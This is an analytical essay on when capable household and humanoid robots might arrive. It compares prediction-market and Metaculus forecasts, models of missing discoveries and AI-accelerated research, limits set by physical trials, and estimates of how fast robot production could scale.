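Manifold is a site where people bet play money, called mana, on future events. The price of a bet serves as a probability. Its market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* before 2030 stood at 49% in December 2025, with about 640 traders. The detailed conditions make it one of the more useful forecasts of home robots. A robot must:

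- work in a variety of real homes, including ones with more than one level
- do at least five of six complete kinds of chore: cleaning, laundry, dishes, cooking, plant care and pet care
- match or beat the quality of most people's work, in roughly five times the time a person takes
- need human help to fix a failure on no more than 5% of chores
- have independent reviews or similar evidence from real homes, with satisfied users

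These conditions are demanding. Laundry includes ironing and putting clothes away, and cooking includes planning the meal. Figure's humanoid failed at 44% of its chores in unfamiliar homes. To meet the conditions, it would have to cut that rate to about 5% while doing a much wider range of work.

Even so, a robot could meet the conditions without reaching human level. A family that gave it five chores a day would have to step in to help it about every four days. The conditions set no maximum price, and one trader thought the first such robot might cost a million dollars to run.

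The market's price fell from 67% in January 2025 to 52% in July. It was 53% in November, then fell to 49%. A forecast with a fixed deadline should fall somewhat if nothing happens, because less time remains. If the chance of success were the same every year, 67% in January would have become about 59% by December. The price fell ten points further than that, which suggests that traders became more pessimistic even though robots were improving that year.

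Traders disagreed about what the improvements meant. When Figure released its third humanoid, one trader thought ironing was the only laundry task the company hadn't shown in some form. Another replied that a polished promotional video was little evidence of reliability, and that the last part of a problem can be the hardest.

### Small differences in wording

Metaculus has a question about the same kind of robot, with almost the same title. In November 2025, its forecasters gave such a robot a 25% chance of arriving by April 2029 and a 50% chance by August 2032, which implies about a 30% chance before 2030. Manifold traders were at 53% that month. The gap could come partly from differences in the questions' detailed conditions or between the two groups of forecasters.

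The effect of criteria is clearest in two much larger Metaculus questions, one about the first "weakly general" AI system and the other about the first "general" one. In June 2026, about 1,700 people forecast the weakly general system for June 2028, with a range from November 2026 to March 2032. In a March 2026 copy kept by Longterm Wiki, about 1,800 people forecast the general system for September 2032.

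A headline could call either event "AGI", but a weakly general system only needs to pass tests on a computer, such as a text conversation, school mathematics and an old video game. A general system must also control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car from instructions. The robot requirement isn't the only reason for the later date, since the general system must also pass a harder conversation test and a programming test. But it is probably a large reason, because AI already does very well at programming. The date for the general system also isn't very stable. Longterm Wiki recorded it as April 2033 in late February, so the estimate moved seven months in less than three weeks.

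The questions' criteria also help explain why forecasters expect a robot to build a house nine years before one changes a diaper. The diaper question, Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024), requires a product that the public can buy and that handles an infant safely without help. The house question is about ability, so nobody has to sell the robot to parents or convince a regulator that it is safe around babies. A robot building a house can also pick up a dropped plank and try again.

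The difficulty of a furniture-assembly test depends heavily on whether the robot may practise. The Manifold market *Robot assembles IKEA furniture using printed instructions, before 2030?* stood at 40% in November 2025, with 55 traders. It requires a commercially available robot that can build most one-person IKEA products, but the maker may train it specifically for the task. Epoch AI's version rules out training on the product used in the test. A company could meet Manifold's criteria by collecting demonstrations of hundreds of IKEA products, and its robot might still fail Epoch AI's test.

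### How much weight the forecasts deserve

Experts haven't been clearly better forecasters than superforecasters, even though they know which results are new and which demonstrations are easy to stage. The Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on 38 questions from an earlier tournament on long-term risks, all resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and much better than educated members of the public, but both groups underestimated AI progress.

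Moving every robot forecast earlier to correct for this would be a mistake, because the researchers surveyed in 2016 were too optimistic about robots handling objects. LEAP's experts did underestimate progress in mathematics. In 2025 their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI did so in 2026, but the experts' error there is little help in predicting when a robot will be able to wash a greasy pan.

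Metaculus and Manifold have the advantage that anyone can revise a forecast when news arrives, but most of their robot questions have few forecasters. When a question has only 16 or 18, two or three newcomers with strong views can move the median by years.

A larger crowd would help less than one might expect, because forecasters read the same news and can see one another's estimates. Suppose n people make equally good forecasts, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

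n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. If ρ is 0.5, 18 people are worth 1.9 independent forecasters, and 1,800 people are worth 2.0. Nobody has measured ρ for robot questions, so 0.5 is only an illustration, but the forecasters clearly share sources. The same April 2026 announcement from Physical Intelligence appears among the reasons for optimism on both the $20,000 robot and the computer-building robot.

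Play-money prices on Manifold partly reflect who still has mana to bet. One trader placed a large bet at 46% and would have kept buying up to 70% with unlimited mana. Another was confident but had no mana left. The smallest markets deserve little weight. RemNi's market, *Will 1M humanoid robots be manufactured before 2033?*, drew 19 traders, who put the chance at 76% in December 2025. Bank of America expects makers to pass a million in 2029.

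### Missing discoveries or missing demand

Forecasters who expect early dates mostly point to progress already under way. On the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks*, they cite research on learning from video, Chinese mass production, falling prices, and labour shortages in ageing Asian countries. On *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, they add that computer parts are standardised, so a skill learned on one machine should be easier to apply to another. These reasons fit the incentive explanation fairly well, since they assume existing methods will keep improving as companies pay for data and factories.

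Forecasters who expect later dates give mostly technical reasons, but few say that a discovery is missing. They mention that complex tasks still require teleoperation, and that building a computer means handling several parts at once with millimetre precision. Some also worry about motor wear and safety certification. One Manifold trader suspected that the necessary AI models already existed and that the supply of spare parts and repair shops would cause the delay. Another trader, in an August 2025 copy of the market, saw software as the only bottleneck.

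GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances, offers a clearer version of the breakthrough explanation. Its *Robotics and Embodied Intelligence* puts major breakthroughs in robot hardware another 15 years of research away. By contrast, none of the engineers Quanta Magazine interviewed thought that hands needed a true material breakthrough.

Few forecasters expect a shortage of money. In December 2026, 31 people on Metaculus gave an 80% chance that before 2031 some organisation or state would launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing, up nine percentage points in a week. Denain and Rivière (2026) argue in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that a robot able to replace a manual worker at a fraction of the cost would face nearly unlimited demand. If forecasters expect this much money and still don't expect a small house until 2032, they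 presumably think that some of the remaining work takes time however much anyone spends. This inference is weak, because different people answered each question and a manufacturing project pays for factories more than for research.

Demand matters more in forecasts of wide use. One Manifold trader argued that a robot good enough for housework would earn more in a shop or warehouse, so suppliers would serve businesses first and homes might wait decades. Another pointed out that this was irrelevant to the bet, which doesn't require robots to be on general sale. The outcome of Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers* depends on how many employers use robots, and forecasters there consider leasing, wages and trade unions as well as whether the machines are ready.

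## Models of timing: discoveries, AI-run research and mass production

Few forecasters who expect a long wait for capable robots say how many problems remain or how quickly researchers solve problems of that kind. A simple model turns both guesses into a probability. Suppose human-level robots need k more discoveries, each has the same chance p of arriving in any year, and no discovery makes another more or less likely. The chance that a given discovery is still missing after t years is (1 − p)ᵗ, so the chance that all k have arrived is

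P = [1 − (1 − p)ᵗ]ᵏ.

As an invented example, suppose three discoveries are missing: touch sensors that last, a way to learn new tasks reliably from one demonstration, and legs that are safe around people. If each has a 10% chance of arriving each year, it has a 65% chance of arriving within ten years (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The chance of getting all three in that time is 0.651³, or 28%.

| Missing discoveries | Yearly chance of each | Chance of all within ten years | Years until that chance reaches 50% |
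|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 65% | 7 |
| 3 | 10% | 28% | 15 |
| 3 | 30% | 92% | 5 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.6% | 79 |
| 14 | 10% | 0.2% | 29 |

The number of discoveries is a guess, because nobody has a list of them and researchers often find the next problem only after solving the last one. Jang counted 14 skills in opening a packet of dates, and someone who treated each as a separate problem would use the bottom row. Under the incentive explanation, the number is zero, so P is 100% from the start and the date depends on spending.

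The assumption that the three problems are independent is also a guess. If a single new learning method solved all three, the chance of success within ten years would be 65%. If researchers had to solve them in order and solved at most one a year, the chance would be 7%.

The yearly chances depend on the precedent one chooses. Computer vision took about half a century, which suggests a 2% chance per year, but robots did most of Holson's household tasks within months. Experts also misjudge rates in fields they follow closely, as their forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics showed.

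The model is still useful for identifying which disagreements matter. In the example, tripling the yearly chance helps more than removing two of the three problems. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether AI that automates research would speed up robotics that much.

### The case that AI would soon solve robotics

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives the best-known account of how this might happen. By September 2027, an AI company has a system that is better at AI research than any person, and runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human speed. By mid-2028 its successor far exceeds human experts in every field.

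In one of the scenario's two endings, the United States and China then set up special economic zones with few regulations. AI designs the factories and instructs human builders through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. The zones' economy would double in about a year on its own, but it grows faster because it can buy from the ordinary economy.

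Kokotajlo's forecasts have since moved both later and earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. Mid-2028 is still at least nine months later than the scenario's pace, because the scenario has a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, by September 2027. If everything else kept the scenario's pace, the zones would reach a million robots a month in late 2029 or later.

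Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), calling it "strikingly plausible" that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized*, he regards robotics as mostly a problem of machine-learning algorithms, which superintelligent AI would solve along with much else. He accepts that new ideas may get harder to find, but thinks this is very unlikely to exactly cancel out the gains from automation.

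*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, concludes from US industrial data that a fully automated economy run by robots could double its output roughly every year. *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes his method. The method uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, such as the steel and electricity that go into a dollar's worth of machine tools. If labour is free, a machine-building economy needs only these inputs and existing machines to make more machines. For example, if machines worth $100 billion can produce $70 billion of new machines a year after repairs, and all the new machines go straight to work, the stock doubles in about a year.

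Free labour is a very large assumption because it requires robots that can already do all the physical work. Binder's calculation therefore gives a growth rate for the years after human-level robots arrive, but not when they will arrive. He expects robots to spread once AI can do human cognitive work. Whether this would happen depends on whether robotics is mostly a problem of algorithms, as Aschenbrenner claims.

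### How well AI does research now

AI has already begun to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a November 2026 report by the evaluation group METR on this effect at Anthropic. METR found that AI capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks this puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this report, says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

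If robotics research also went twice as fast, the chance of making all three discoveries within ten years would rise from 28% to 68%. But people still direct much of the work that AI is speeding up. The *Technical primer* that the British government's AI Security Institute published on 30 November 2026 says that AI agents write code and run experiments, while people set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

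AI has done much worse when researchers left those judgments to it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

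Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They asked other AI systems for criticism. Those systems identified many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both stopped after spending less than half of their model budget. A repeat of one project with a different model and software had nearly all the same problems.

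Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and companies have since released stronger models. But a different kind of test gave a similar result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

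AI can clearly find new ideas in mathematics, where a computer can check each proof. Whether today's agents can speed up robotics therefore depends partly on what robotics still lacks. They should help a good deal if known methods need better simulators, training code or gaits, but are less likely to help if robots need a new idea that nobody can score automatically.

### The slowness of physical trials

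Even an AI that was excellent at research would have to test its ideas on real robots, as Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* points out. Each trial takes robot time, requires someone or something to put the objects back, and adds wear to the machine, according to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that improve themselves. Restoring an earlier version of the software doesn't repair an object the robot has broken. Automatic checks can also be wrong. If a sensor counts a bad grasp as a success, the robot learns to repeat it.

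These delays limit how much faster thinking can help. Let f be the share of a project's time that goes on physical trials, and let AI do everything else s times as fast. The whole project then goes

1 / [f + (1 − f)/s]

times as fast. If trials take half the time, the project can't go more than twice as fast, however large s becomes. Raising a yearly chance of discovery from 10% to 30% requires research to go about 3.4 times as fast, which is possible only if trials take less than 30% of the time. Nobody has measured f for robotics as a whole. AI could reduce it by learning more from each trial, by running many robots at once, or by replacing some trials with simulation, within the limits that contact imposes.

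Research on touch and hands probably depends heavily on physical trials. An AI system could propose a layout for touch sensors, but someone would have to make the skin, use it hard for a month and see what broke. The skin's readings would also provide training data that robots now lack, and collecting them requires hands to touch real things. Inference Magazine notes that an average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, compared with 9 for NASA's Robonaut 2 and 4 for the Shadow hand, though both robot hands are old designs. ARIA, a British research agency, is funding artificial skins, artificial muscles and joints that need fewer gears. AI could reduce the number of prototypes such projects need, but they would still need some. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter, lists data from real-world experiments among the bottlenecks that could remain after AI learns to do open-ended research.

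A reader of Inference Magazine's article replied that AI might not need to do robotics research. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, the reader argued, so an AI system that exceeded human intelligence should be able to do the same. Like Tedrake's argument about teleoperation, this applies only to tasks that existing robot hands can do. Today's language models are also still poor at controlling even a simulated humanoid.

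### Measured cases of AI speeding up work on robots

Eight Anthropic researchers, none of them a robotics expert, split into two teams to program a robot dog (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025). The team that could use Claude took about half as long as the team that couldn't. Anthropic then timed a newer model doing the same work on its own (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, *Project Fetch*, 2026).

| Who programmed the robot | Time for four tasks that both teams completed |
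|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
| People with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

The tasks included connecting to the robot dog's camera and distance sensor. Claude set up the robot 19 times as fast as people who had its help, but it failed at the part that required controlled contact. When it had to make the dog nudge a beach ball back to its starting point, it got the robot behind the ball but couldn't control the push. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience did program the dog to fetch the ball.

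A more ambitious experiment let AI agents do the research itself. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, connected coding agents to as many as eight two-armed robots. The work had two stages:

1. People recorded a few minutes of successes and failures. Using these and further human feedback, the agents wrote programs to check each attempt and put the objects back.
2. Without further help, the agents read papers, changed the training code, ran the robots, studied the failures and copied one another's best ideas.

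The agents developed robot skills that succeeded 99% of the time at several delicate tasks, including putting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie. On the pin task, they reached 100% sooner than a leading method that relies on human corrections. But these scores allow eight retries. A robot with eight independent tries could score 99% with only a 44% chance of success on each.

Using eight robots instead of one made the research only about two and a half times as fast. The agents learned to push a T-shaped block into position in about two hours instead of five, and learned the pin task in about 40 minutes instead of more than 90. Each robot was idle for more of the time because the agents spent longer reading about one another's work. Model use also rose much faster than research time fell.

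The block task also shows how much harder real trials are than simulated ones. All three types of coding agent solved it in simulation, but two failed on real robots, where friction and movement varied between attempts.

These gains come from the tedious work of resetting, testing and adjusting that slows robotics laboratories down, but they don't yet show that research can accelerate itself. That would require an improvement from one round to make the system better at finding the next. Luo and colleagues found no physical study that had isolated such an effect. In one study they cite, robots that collected extra data on their own often improved only modestly before levelling off, and sometimes got worse.

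### From one capable robot to millions

A capable robot would still have to be manufactured in large numbers. Denain and Rivière estimated how quickly that could happen in two ways. The first looked at how fast robot production is growing and how much past emergencies sped up other industries, and the second at which factories and parts would run short. They assume almost unlimited demand, plenty of money, and an expansion run by ordinary people, without superintelligent managers or robots that build robots.

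Makers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and production had been doubling every six months. They also produced 81,000 four-legged robots, with production doubling every ten months. Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid trend, partly because it started from almost nothing. However, it has held so far. At that rate, makers would produce 64,000 humanoids in 2026, including about 39,000 in the first nine months, close to the number they actually shipped in that period.

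The historical comparisons measure how many times larger production became each year, before and after a surge in demand.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | ×1.0 | ×4.65 | 4.7 |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | ×1.25 | ×2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | ×2.57 | ×4.47 | 1.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | ×1.0 | ×1.7 | 1.7 |
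| Soviet tanks, Second World War | ×1.32 | ×1.91 | 1.4 |
| Camera-guided drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | ×1.11 | ×1.32 | 1.2 |

Denain and Rivière use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, taken from the cases they consider most comparable. This range excludes the highest and lowest figures in the table. They then suppose that a capable robot causes a surge in demand at the end of 2027, when makers are producing about 200,000 humanoids a year. If production then followed the historical pattern, it would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

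Estimates based on factories and parts are somewhat lower. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting a car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. The estimate is based on a production target for Agility's factory, which Denain and Rivière cut by 40%. The factory actually makes far fewer robots than even the reduced target, but car plants do achieve a similar output for their size.

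The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints. Current production of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of it went to them. With strong demand, suppliers could expand production 10 to 30 times by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million a year. Considering both factories and parts, Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

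These ceilings are for robots with simple hands. Highly dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot, which would cut the ceiling from 5–15 million to 1.7–5 million. Human-level robots would probably need such hands, unless better software could make up for simpler ones.

If production grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 a year to 3 million a year over the three years, makers would complete the millionth robot after slightly less than two years and about 3 million by the end. If it reached 10 million a year, they would complete the millionth after about a year and a half and about 7.5 million in total. Growth would be slower at first, because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. Two to three years is therefore a reasonable estimate of the time from a capable robot to the first million or more. It could take longer if the robot needed parts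 that nobody yet made in quantity. Even in wartime, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

In *AI 2027*, production reaches 12 million robots a year by the end of 2028. Denain and Rivière would expect about that many two years later, if nearly everything went well. The scenario relies on superintelligent AI to run the factories, which Denain and Rivière leave out. Production figures also depend on what counts as a robot, since in 2025 the world already made almost three million wheeled robots a month, most of them vacuum cleaners.

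New robots also take time to deploy. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that the Chinese maker Agibot needed about four months to get its first robot workstation running at a factory, but only one to two weeks for each copy. A robot that needed no special setup would avoid most of this delay.

A few million robots would do only a small part of the world's physical work, which occupies billions of people. If production started at 3 to 10 million robots a year and doubled every year after 2030, the rate Binder calculates for a fully automated economy, there would be a billion robots by 2037 or 2038, ignoring any that wear out. That is nine to eleven years after the capable robot arrives, about half the minimum time Brooks allows for new hardware to spread widely.
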